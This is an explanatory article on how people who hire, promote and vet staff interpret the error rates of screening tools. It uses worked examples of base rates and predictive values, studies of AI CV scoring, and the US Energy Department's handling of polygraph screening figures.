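# How people who hire, promote and vet staff interpret the error rates of predictive tools, and why knowing the figures often fails to change their decisions

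## What hiring and screening tools predict and how their errors are counted

Employers have long used tests to choose staff, and many now also use software that scores or ranks people. A predictive tool here means any test, scoring model or AI system that helps forecast how a person will perform or behave at work. The person may be applying for a job, hoping for a promotion or undergoing security vetting, the checks made before someone gets access to secret or sensitive work. Usually a recruiter, manager or official sees the tool's output and makes or approves the decision.

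Every hiring or screening tool makes mistakes, and its maker or an outside researcher can often estimate its error rate. That figure should help a decision-maker judge when to follow the tool and when to overrule it. But people often misread it, and some who read it correctly go on deciding much as they did before. Part of the difficulty is that a single tool has several error rates, which can differ widely, and an employer cannot measure all of them from its own records.

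### From a score to a decision

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Its guide for applicants, *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), describes a typical process. The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. Applicants who score below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked at their applications.

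Employers mostly use these tools early in hiring, for jobs that attract many applicants or applicants with little experience, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Some tools score written applications, some score games or psychometric tests, and some predict personality from the language and tone of a video interview. In one of the regulator's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements. Recruiters cannot read that many applications, so the score determines much of the outcome even where company policy leaves decisions to people. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are probably relying on decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part.

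*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on one vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. The vendor, pymetrics, tests applicants with short online games. A model scores each application between 0 and 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 separates "recommend" from "do not recommend". Some clients see the result as red, yellow or green, and others see five tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cutoff. Because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, the researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection.

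The same study shows that a score can measure something quite different from what an employer wants to know. For each client, pymetrics trained its model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays like the present staff. The score does not measure whether people who play that way do the job well. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built CV-screening models to predict another outcome, whether an applicant, once interviewed, would receive and accept an offer.

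In promotion, a tool's output usually goes to managers who already know the person. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘It’s very objective’*, reports that Wonder, entrepreneur Marc Lore's company, uses an AI algorithm to determine who gets promoted. In security vetting, the output is more often a risk flag, and an official then decides whether to investigate further or withhold clearance.

### Counting the mistakes

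Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them would do it well. A tool recommends 80% of those 200 and 20% of the other 800.

| | Tool recommends | Tool does not recommend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Unsuitable | 160 (false positives) | 640 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the trait, here 20%. A false positive is a person who lacks the trait but whom the tool identifies as having it. A false negative is a person who has the trait but whom the tool misses. A hiring textbook, eCampusOntario's *The Importance of Selection Decisions*, calls the first a "hired failure", which it describes as a costly error, and the second a "not-hired success", which it describes as a missed opportunity. In vetting, the trait is dangerousness, so the consequences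 are reversed. A false positive brings suspicion on a harmless person, and a false negative lets a real risk through.

The tool classifies 160 suitable and 640 unsuitable applicants correctly, 800 out of 1,000, so it is 80% accurate. Yet only 160 of the 320 people it recommends are suitable. That share, 50%, is the positive predictive value, which a recruiter needs when considering a recommended applicant. The two percentages differ because accuracy covers all applicants and the positive predictive value covers only those the tool recommended. A salesperson could truthfully quote 16%, 20% or 50% as "the error rate", because the 160 mistaken recommendations are 16% of all applicants, 20% of the unsuitable applicants and 50% of the recommended ones.

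Accuracy can also be the same for a useful tool and a useless rule. Rejecting all 1,000 applicants would be right 800 times, which matches the tool's 80% accuracy, but it would find nobody suitable. The tool is more useful to an employer with posts to fill, because half of the applicants it recommends are suitable, compared with one in five in the whole pool.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it for medical tests, and it carries over to hiring unchanged:

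positive predictive value = (s × b) ÷ [(s × b) + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of suitable people whom the tool recommends (its sensitivity), and f is the share of unsuitable people whom it also recommends (its false positive rate, or one minus its specificity). In the example this gives 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. If half the applicants had been suitable, the same tool would have reached 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that medical statisticians treat sensitivity and specificity as roughly fixed properties of a test at a given cut-off, while the predictive values change with the base rate. A vendor can therefore report s and f from its own trials, but it cannot tell an employer what share of the tool's recommendations will be correct without knowing what share of that employer's applicants are suitable.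 This dependence on the base rate leads to some notorious misreadings when the trait is rare, as in security vetting.

Tools that give a probability rather than just a verdict can also be judged on their calibration. A tool is calibrated if about 70% of the people to whom it assigns a 70% chance turn out to be suitable, about 30% of those at 30%, and so on. A calibrated tool may still be unable to tell suitable people from unsuitable ones. If it assigned a 20% chance to each of the 1,000 applicants, it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. Conversely, halving every probability from a calibrated tool would ruin its calibration without changing how it ranks applicants. Many products display a "match score", such as 78%, that a recruiter could easily mistake for a probability even though it may not be one.

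An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that organisations disclose an "error profile" that gives false positives and false negatives separately for each group. In their illustration, a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases overall is wrong in 3% of cases for one group and 35% for another.

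### What an exact-looking score hides

Someone has to choose the tool's cut-off. Suppose the employer in the example raises it, and the tool now recommends half of the suitable applicants and 5% of the unsuitable ones. It recommends 140 people, of whom 100 are suitable, so the positive predictive value rises from 50% to 71%. Accuracy also rises, to 86%, but the tool now rejects 100 suitable people, up from 40. Whether the higher cut-off is better depends on how much harm a bad hire does compared with missing a good one, which neither percentage measures.

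Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, uses invented data for 1,000 people who take a moderately good test. If the employer hires everybody, 55% succeed. If it hires only those above the highest cut-off, 78% succeed and 22% still fail. Allred advises setting the cut-off according to how serious a failed hire would be, and showing employers the success rate at each possible cut-off so that they can choose.

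AI models make cut-offs harder to interpret because they use the same scale differently. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four large language models 210 CVs written for 14 jobs. They asked each model for a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a decision to shortlist or reject. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own decisions was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. One software engineer's CV met every requirement and scored 72.0 on average from the model whose cut-off was 53. An employer using another model's cut-off of 73 would have rejected it. When the researchers deleted three required qualifications from that CV, its score fell to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time, so a recruiter who saw only the recommendation would not have known that anything was missing.

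A second gap is that employers don't see how the applicants they reject would have performed. If the employer hires all 320 recommended applicants and reviews them a year later, it can calculate the positive predictive value from the 160 who do well. But it doesn't know that it turned away 40 suitable people, so it can't calculate the tool's sensitivity or accuracy. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls this the selective labels problem: outcomes exist only for the people whom earlier decision-makers let through. Those decision-makers may also have acted on things that no dataset records, such as how someone came across in an interview, so the people they let through may not be representative of those they rejected. An employer could solve this by testing a group of people and hiring them all regardless of their scores, as Allred's examples assume, but few would want to pay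 for that.

Researchers have found partial ways round the problem. Li and colleagues studied a large American firm's records, but knew the outcomes only of applicants who had reached an interview. They first compared high and low scorers within that group. They then used interviewed applicants with similar CVs to estimate how the others would have fared. Finally, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some strict and some lenient. Applicants let through by strict screeners did no better than those let through by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners were not selecting for hidden quality. By the second method, the firm would have hired an estimated 32% of the applicants chosen by a standard machine-learning model, compared with 10% of those chosen by its recruiters. The results favoured the models under all three methods, but each method rests on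 assumptions. The study also mainly measured whether applicants would be hired, and had performance ratings for only a small number of people.

Cofone and Strandburg observe that organisations seldom know the right decision in each case, because if they did, they would not need the tool. Organisations can approximate it by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly or by checking later how past decisions turned out.

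Third, a score doesn't show that a second run might have produced a different one. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*. For the test, described in the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members wrote truthful CVs, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. The group created ten identical listings for each job and submitted the same CV to all ten. On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the group submitted the same CV ten times to a single listing.

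The spread mattered once Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. That threshold lies inside the legal officer's range, so an identical application could succeed or fail by luck. Two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 also went into the reject folder while others with the same score did not, possibly because of a technical fault. Manatal was more consistent with the human-written CVs, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match, but it gave a CV written by ChatGPT 55% one time and 78% another. Both platforms scored the ChatGPT versions higher than the human ones, even though the ChatGPT versions contained unfilled placeholders where the applicant's degree should have been. The group remarks that the scores "carry an air of authority", and a score such as 7.23 does look more precise than it can be when the range is 1.73 points.

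The test was small and used free trial accounts. Manatal did not respond. Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI evaluation of CVs involves some variability, but replied that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since moved to newer AI models, revised its scoring and begun letting recruiters replace a score with their own. It also said it releases a new version about once a month. Frequent updates are a fair answer to criticism of an old version, but they also mean that an error rate measured in spring may no longer apply by autumn.

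Other tests suggest that inconsistency depends heavily on the model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had AI models rate identical CVs repeatedly and expressed the spread of the ratings as a percentage of their average. The spread was close to zero for some models but reached 29.5% for one. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models judged the same CVs and reached different final verdicts on 39% of them. The pymetrics models, by contrast, always return the same score for the same gameplay. This consistency is useful, but a consistent tool can still repeat the same mistake.

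*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of CVs in which one applicant was clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs, but this does not mean that 96% of hires would be correct. Models did worse as the two CVs became more alike, which is probably the usual situation near the top of a pile. The study concludes that customers cannot meaningfully assess how reliable a tool is without minimum standards or open test data.

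### Knowing the rate and acting on it

If a recruiter does receive a sound figure, there are two ways to check whether they have understood it, and these can give different results.

One way to test whether recruiters understand a tool's error rate is to ask them how many of the 320 recommended applicants in the table are suitable. Someone who answers 160, and can explain why an 80% accurate tool is wrong about half the people it recommends, has statistical understanding. Another way is to watch what recruiters do, which tests felt understanding, a grasp of the error rate that shows in confidence and choices. An experimenter might tell one group of recruiters that half of a tool's recommendations are good and another group that 90% are, then compare how sure each group is about a recommended applicant and how closely it checks the CV. If both groups can state their figure correctly but behave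 alike, this suggests that they have statistical understanding without felt understanding. However, a recruiter may grasp the figure and still have reasons to set it aside, such as a quota of interviews to fill or information that the tool doesn't use.

To measure a tool's weight, meaning how far its output shifts a decision, researchers mostly use a set-up in which people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" records how often people abandon their first answer for the tool's. The "weight of advice" works on a continuous scale:

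weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (tool's answer − first answer)

A manager first rates a candidate at 40, sees that the tool's rating is 80, and settles on 50. The manager has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, which means giving the tool's rating a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted its rating. Neither is good or bad in itself, since a poor tool deserves little weight.

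Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on a tool in the right cases. Someone may report high trust in a tool simply because it tends to agree with them. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so the experiments are a better guide to measuring reliance than to how experienced recruiters behave.

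Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 promotion cases. The manager accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and overrides 8. Of the 20 wrong answers, the manager overrides 6 and accepts 14. The final decisions are right in 78 cases (72 plus 6), two fewer than if the manager had accepted every answer.

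The manager in this example has some ability to spot errors, overriding the tool 30% of the time when it is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. But the tool's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by four to one, so to do better than the tool alone, the manager would have to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio is higher for a more accurate tool. Accepting every answer would score 80, but it would not be appropriate reliance either, since all 20 errors would go through.

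The 72 acceptances do not show that the tool influenced the manager, who may have reached the same view independently. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore count only the cases in which the person and the tool disagreed at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the two ratios these studies use. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the tool's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the tool was wrong.

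Suppose the manager started out wrong in 20 of the 80 cases that the tool got right and switched in 12 of them, and started out right in 10 of the 20 cases that the tool got wrong and held firm in 6. Both ratios are then 60%. The manager would have been right 70 times alone and was right 78 times with the tool, but the tool alone would have been right 80 times. These counts treat all mistakes as equally bad. An employer might reasonably prefer the 78 to the 80 if the 6 errors that the manager caught would have put unfit people in charge of others, while the 8 correct answers that the manager rejected only delayed some deserved promotions.

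## How a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms

People often read error rates backwards. A recruiter who is told that a tool flags 95% of fraudsters may conclude that a flagged applicant is 95% likely to be a fraudster. To judge that applicant, the recruiter needs to know the share of flagged people who are fraudsters, which is called the positive predictive value. It can differ greatly from the share of fraudsters who are flagged, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball.

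*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an invented example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 flagged essays, about 16%, are AI-written. If half the essays were AI-written, 95% of the flagged essays would be.

The arithmetic is easier to follow as a ratio, in which s and f are again the shares of people with and without the trait whom the tool flags, and b is the base rate:

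false alarms per correct flag = (f ÷ s) × (1 − b) ÷ b

The first part, f ÷ s, depends on the tool, and the rest depends on the group. For the essay detector, f ÷ s is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 in 19. If 1 essay in 100 is AI-written, there are 99 human essays for each AI-written one, which gives about 5.2 false alarms per correct flag. If 1 in 1,000 is AI-written, there are about 53 false alarms per correct flag, because the detector's error rates are the same but there are about ten times as many human essays for each AI-written one. When only one person in 1,000 has a trait, most flags will be false unless the rate at which the tool flags people without the trait is less than about a thousandth of the rate at which it flags people with it.

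### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Security vetting is especially prone to this problem because spies are rare. The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening staff with polygraphs in 1999. A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The department later commissioned the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the evidence.

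A table in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the expected results of testing an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, using two thresholds for failing the test. People fail at the "suspicious" threshold if they show fairly weak signs of deception, but at the "friendly" threshold only if the signs are much stronger. The last two rows below are calculated from the Council's numbers.

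| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail (caught) | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass (missed) | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail (flagged) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 84.0% | 99.5% |

At the suspicious threshold, the test flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The friendly threshold removes most of those false alarms but misses 8 of the 10 spies. At that threshold the test is right 99.5% of the time, while an agency that cleared everyone without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time.

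The test does provide some information. Before taking it, an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Failing raises that chance to about 1 in 200 at the suspicious threshold and 1 in 20 at the friendly one. But passing at the friendly threshold lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,245, so a pass is hardly any reason to trust someone more.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt among criminal suspects. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the National Research Council calculates that between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The second part of the formula, the ratio of innocent to guilty people, is 1 in this group, compared with 999 when one employee in 1,000 is a spy. The Council therefore warns against assuming that a polygraph that works adequately in criminal investigations will also work for screening.

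The table also assumes a more accurate polygraph than the Council expected in real screening. It uses an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would show stronger signs of deception than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. All 57 studies behind the Council's accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them simulated screening. The American Polygraph Association sees no reason to expect much lower accuracy in screening, and cites 80 research projects with accuracy between 80% and 98%, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007). But even if the polygraph were right about 98% of spies and 98% of loyal employees, it would flag about 200 loyal employees and 10 spies in the Council's workforce, so about 95% of the people who failed would still be loyal.

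The same problem can arise when investigators test many people to find the source of a particular leak. US investigators polygraphed roughly 50 members of the military's Joint Staff to find people who had leaked to journalists (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). If exactly one of the 50 were a leaker, a test with the error rates of the suspicious threshold would probably flag that person and about eight innocent colleagues. O'Neill (2026), drawing on a 27-year CIA career, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that such tests can appear to give certainty.

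### Why whole numbers help

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give the base rate too little weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated it by giving two groups of people different base rates and finding that the groups' final estimates were indistinguishable. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people confuse the chance that someone with a trait will show the evidence with the chance that someone who shows the evidence has the trait.

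Doctors make this mistake too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, in which mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Many doctors instead estimate that share as 80%, or as the difference between the two accuracy figures.

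One remedy is to state the problem in natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people. In percentages, 0.1% of employees are spies, and at the Council's suspicious threshold 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail. In natural frequencies, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, 8 of those 10 fail, and so do 1,598 of the 9,990 others. The reader then only has to compare the 8 spies who fail with the total of 1,606 people who fail. Writing "80 out of 100 spies and 16 out of 100 loyal employees" would not help, because it presents the figures as if the two groups were the same size and so hides how rare spies are.

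Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, gave 259 business students and 181 executives seven minutes to solve two business problems. Each person saw both problems in percentages or both in natural frequencies. In one problem, supplier A provides 30% of a company's materials and supplier B provides the rest. 15% of A's materials and 10% of B's are defective, and participants had to find the chance that a defective item came from A. In natural frequencies, 45 of A's 300 items and 70 of B's 700 are defective, so the answer is 45 out of 115, or 39%. The researchers accepted any answer within one percentage point, and a correct ratio even if the participant had not converted it to a percentage.

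Natural frequencies nearly doubled the share of correct answers, from 19.7% to 38.8%. Having heard of Bayes' rule made no difference among the students the researchers asked about it. Most wrong answers were too low, whereas in the spy and cancer examples people typically answer far too high. The same confusion could produce both errors. Someone who mistakes the 15% defect rate for the answer to the supplier problem is 24 points too low, but an answer of 80% for the chance that an employee who fails the test is a spy is nearly 80 points too high.

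Other experiments found larger gains. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which medical students worked on four problems, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared written problems with tree diagrams, which show a group splitting into subgroups. But Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found much poorer results.

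| Evidence | Correct with percentages or probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies | Still wrong with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffrage and colleagues, students and executives | 19.7% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students | 7% | 45% | 55% |
| *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, text | 6% | 42% | 58% |
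| The same study, tree diagrams | 22% | 60% | 40% |
| Meta-analysis cited by Weber and colleagues | 4% | 24% | 76% |

Researchers disagree about why natural frequencies help. One explanation is that human minds developed to learn from counting events as they happen, so counts suit them better than percentages. Another, the "nested sets" explanation, is that counts help only because they make it easy to see one group inside another, such as the spies among the people who failed. On that view, any format that shows the groups clearly should work as well. The two explanations overlap because natural frequencies use counts and also show how the groups are related. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes them as making the relation of part to whole transparent.

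Tree diagrams that showed the groups raised the success rate from 6% to 22% even with probabilities, as the nested-sets explanation predicts. But the rate was 42% with natural frequencies in plain text, so showing the groups does not seem to explain the whole benefit. Easier arithmetic may explain much of the rest. Weber and colleagues found that many people who received natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities before calculating, and so lost the advantage.

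Helping people interpret a test result correctly may not change how useful they find the information. In the experiment reported in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody given percentages worked out what a test result meant, compared with almost 30% of those given natural frequencies. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they rated the information.

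A biased tool can make base-rate neglect worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide, with help from an AI model, whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers trained one version of the model on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to judge when to follow the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study was small and used lay people, but the same risk could arise with a vetting tool trained on data with a far higher share of security threats than any real workforce.

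### What the Energy Department did with the figures

The Council's table used the format that works best in experiments, whole numbers for a single workforce. Officials who received it could easily see that 8 of the 1,606 people who failed at the suspicious threshold were spies. Their response is therefore rare evidence of how decision-makers act on a clearly presented error rate.

The polygraph programme covered about 800 people in early 1999. According to Cumming, Congress then expanded it, first to 13,000 and then to more than 20,000. In 2001 Congress told the department to write new rules that took account of the Council's review and minimised the risk of leaks. In April 2003 the department proposed to keep its existing rules.

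The department's notice in the Federal Register (2003) accurately explained that, because so few employees are threats, the Council expected any setting to produce either many false positives or many false negatives. But the department was unwilling to give up a test that, even on a lenient setting, would identify some deceptive people. It read its instructions from Congress as putting "deterrence and detection" first and the consequences of errors second. With the country at war in Iraq, it also wanted to avoid anything people might mistake for a relaxation of controls. It said it already followed the Council's fallback advice to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. Secrecy News' *DOE to Reissue Unaltered Polygraph Regs* (2003) called the decision a testament to "the stubbornness of the security bureaucracy".

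By September the department's position had shifted. Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow, who had reviewed the policy, testified at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). He said he had stared at the Council's table so often that it was "imprinted on my mind", and that the study had changed his opinion, though probably not as much as its authors would like. He recommended cutting mandatory screening from more than 20,000 people to about 4,500, with random tests for some of another 6,000 or so. Under his proposal, nobody would lose access to secrets because of a polygraph result alone. He also wanted everyone involved in access decisions to "truly internalize" the Council's points about both kinds of error.

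Senator Jeff Bingaman said that if the department cut testing to about 5,000 people, it should expect 800 false positives instead of the 1,600 in the Council's table. That would spare many people, but it would not make a failed test any more informative. Halving the number tested would also halve the number of spies in the group, so about 200 loyal employees would still fail for each spy caught. The ratio would improve only if spies were more common among the people still tested. McSlarrow had chosen that group mainly because of the damage a leak of its secrets could do, rather than because its members were more likely to be spies.

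McSlarrow answered that investigators would sort out the false alarms, as they do with anonymous tips. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who had chaired the Council's committee, doubted that an anonymous tip would lead to a full investigation. He also pointed out that the department had no more accurate test to give people who failed the polygraph, and said, "Doing another polygraph is simply not good enough." Doctors can use imperfect screening partly because medicine often has a more accurate second test.

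The Department of Energy's final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further than McSlarrow had proposed and ended general screening without a specific cause. An employee or applicant would take a polygraph if an evaluation raised concerns about foreign connections. Employees would also take one if another agency required it, if they were randomly selected, or if there was a specific incident to investigate. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007. Unlike the earlier cut, testing people because of existing evidence can raise the odds that a person flagged by the test is a spy. If that evidence narrowed the field to a group in which one person in ten was a spy, the suspicious threshold would produce 1.8 false alarms per spy caught instead of 200. Random tests don't raise those odds, and the department kept them for deterrence.

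### Unfelt or outweighed

One way to read this history is that officials could quote the figures without grasping what they implied. The April notice ranked detection above dealing with false negatives, although a false negative is a failure of detection. McSlarrow told the senators that the table assumed "a 90 percent accuracy rate", but 0.90 was the accuracy index, not the share of correct results, which was 84% at the suspicious threshold. More tellingly, he reassured them that the department's actual rate of failed tests was far below the table's 16%. The friendly threshold produces a low rate of failed tests, but it also lets most spies pass. The Council had already inferred from the department's low rate that its threshold was fairly friendly.

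Yet McSlarrow also told the committee that any screening polygraph was certain to miss some spies, and he had ordered a review of a programme that gave people interim clearances partly because they had passed one. Ordering the review suggests that he had some real grasp of this risk, because the programme relied on passes, and a friendly threshold can wrongly make people who pass look safe.

On the other reading, officials understood the figures but cared more about something else. The April notice supports this, because in it the department set out the trade-off and then said what it considered more important. The department's worry about seeming to relax controls in wartime was close to a plea for political cover. Officials also valued admissions. McSlarrow said that screening at other agencies had led people to admit giving secrets to foreign intelligence services, and Cumming cites a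 1983 review that found National Security Agency security officials cared more about admissions than test results. Investigators can check an admission, so its value does not depend on how many failed tests are false alarms.

The evidence for these benefits was thin, however. The Council thought polygraphs probably had some value for deterrence and for obtaining admissions, but only because people believe in them. When Bingaman asked whether any reliable science showed a deterrent effect, McSlarrow replied, "I do not think we know that." Fienberg said his committee had heard many anecdotes about admissions but had never received the written documentation it needed to assess them. He also described tests at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in the 1940s in which nine people admitted to stealing material, although a later examination found that nothing had been stolen.

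Bingaman suspected that polygraphs drove away as many good scientists as spies. The Department of Energy's *DOE Issues Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking On Polygraph Use* (2003) reported that 97.1% of survey responses from people the department had tested were favourable. But the survey was voluntary and could not include anyone who had avoided the job because of the test.

People outside government may also accept false alarms knowingly. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) found that participants were surprisingly accepting of false positives in the mass screening of travellers.

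The April decision fits the second reading better, because the department stated the problem correctly and gave its reasons for going ahead. But a preference for deterrence cannot explain why a low rate of failed tests seemed reassuring, so some misunderstanding probably remained. The department had changed course by September, but that does not show which reading is right. The figures were the same in both months, and in the meantime the department had received mostly critical public comments and senators on its oversight committee had attacked the plan. A better test would be whether security staff relaxed their other checks on people who had passed, but nobody at the hearing presented evidence on that.

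### A hypothetical check for fake applicants

The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for job applicants who use false identities. A hypothetical tool flags 90% of fake applicants and 2% of genuine ones. An employer using it receives 10,000 applications and does not know how many are fake.

| Fake applications | Fakes flagged | Genuine applicants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
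|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97% or 98% in all three cases. If it demonstrated the tool on a sample in which half the applications were fake, 98% of the flags would be correct. In the middle case, a recruiter who relied on that demonstration and rejected everyone flagged would turn away 198 genuine applicants to stop 90 fake ones.

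Unlike the Energy Department, an employer can follow up with a better test, such as checking identity documents on a live video call. Suppose this check catches 95% of fakes and wrongly fails 1% of genuine applicants. In the middle case, if the recruiter checks all 288 flagged applicants, about 86 fakes and 2 genuine people will fail. So few of those who fail are genuine partly because the first check has already raised the share of fakes from 1% to 31%. The second check would work less well if both checks tended to make mistakes about the same people, such as applicants whose documents come from a country that neither system handles well.

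## How wording and charts change what managers understand

Software that checks for fake applicants gives a yes or a no, so an employer can count its mistakes. Job performance is a matter of degree, and researchers who study tests and interviews usually summarise them with a validity coefficient (r), the correlation between people's scores on a selection method and their later performance at work. If r is 0, scores are no guide to performance, and if r is 1, performance rises exactly in line with scores. Researchers can calculate r without deciding who counts as suitable, and can use it to compare very different methods. Voss and Lake (2020), in *Communicating Validity Information to Differentially Experienced Audiences*, use an r of .20 for unstructured job interviews and .57 for structured ones, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers follow a detailed scoring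 method.

Managers often underestimate the predictive value these numbers represent. *Lost in Translation* (Litano, Collmus and Zhang, 2018) describes a director of human resources who misread a correlation of about .50 as a percentage and complained that most selection methods predict "only about 50%".

People with some statistical training tend to make a different mistake. They square the correlation coefficient to get the share of the variation in performance that scores account for, and conclude that the test explains very little. A correlation of .50 becomes 25%, and one of .30 becomes 9%. Zhang (2018), in *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics*, quotes critics of the SAT, an American university admissions test, who objected that it added only 5.4% to the variance explained by school grades. Supporters of admissions tests have cited the same evidence in their favour.

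The squared figure is correct, but it is a poor measure of what an employer gains. If r is .30, people who score one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average on the test will perform, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above average. If the test were perfect, they would perform one standard deviation above average. The imperfect test therefore gives 30% of the perfect test's benefit, even though it explains only 9% of the variance in performance.

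When a test's scores correlate with job performance at r = .30, using them reduces the typical error in predicting one person's performance by only about 5%. The test can still be useful to an employer that hires hundreds of people, but someone judging a single candidate has more reason to be unimpressed.

### Four translations of one correlation

Psychologists have devised several ways to help managers picture r. Those below all start from an r of .30, roughly the correlation in Zhang's data between university grades and scores on the ACT, another American admissions test.

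The common-language effect size turns the correlation into a bet on two people. If an employer picks two applicants at random, how often will the one with the higher score turn out to be the better performer? When scores and performance both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the answer is

0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. For r = .30 this gives 0.5 + 0.305 ÷ 3.142, or about 60%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so a reader who compares 60% with zero will overrate the test. The figure also leaves out how much better the better performer is. And it depends on which pairs the writer has in mind. In the ACT data, a random student who scored above 26 had a 62% chance of getting higher grades than a random student who scored below 26. That comparison excludes pairs in which both students scored high or both scored low, and those are the pairs that the test finds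 hardest to separate.

The binomial effect size display gives two success rates instead, one for the high-scoring half of applicants and one for the low-scoring half:

success rate = 0.5 ± r ÷ 2

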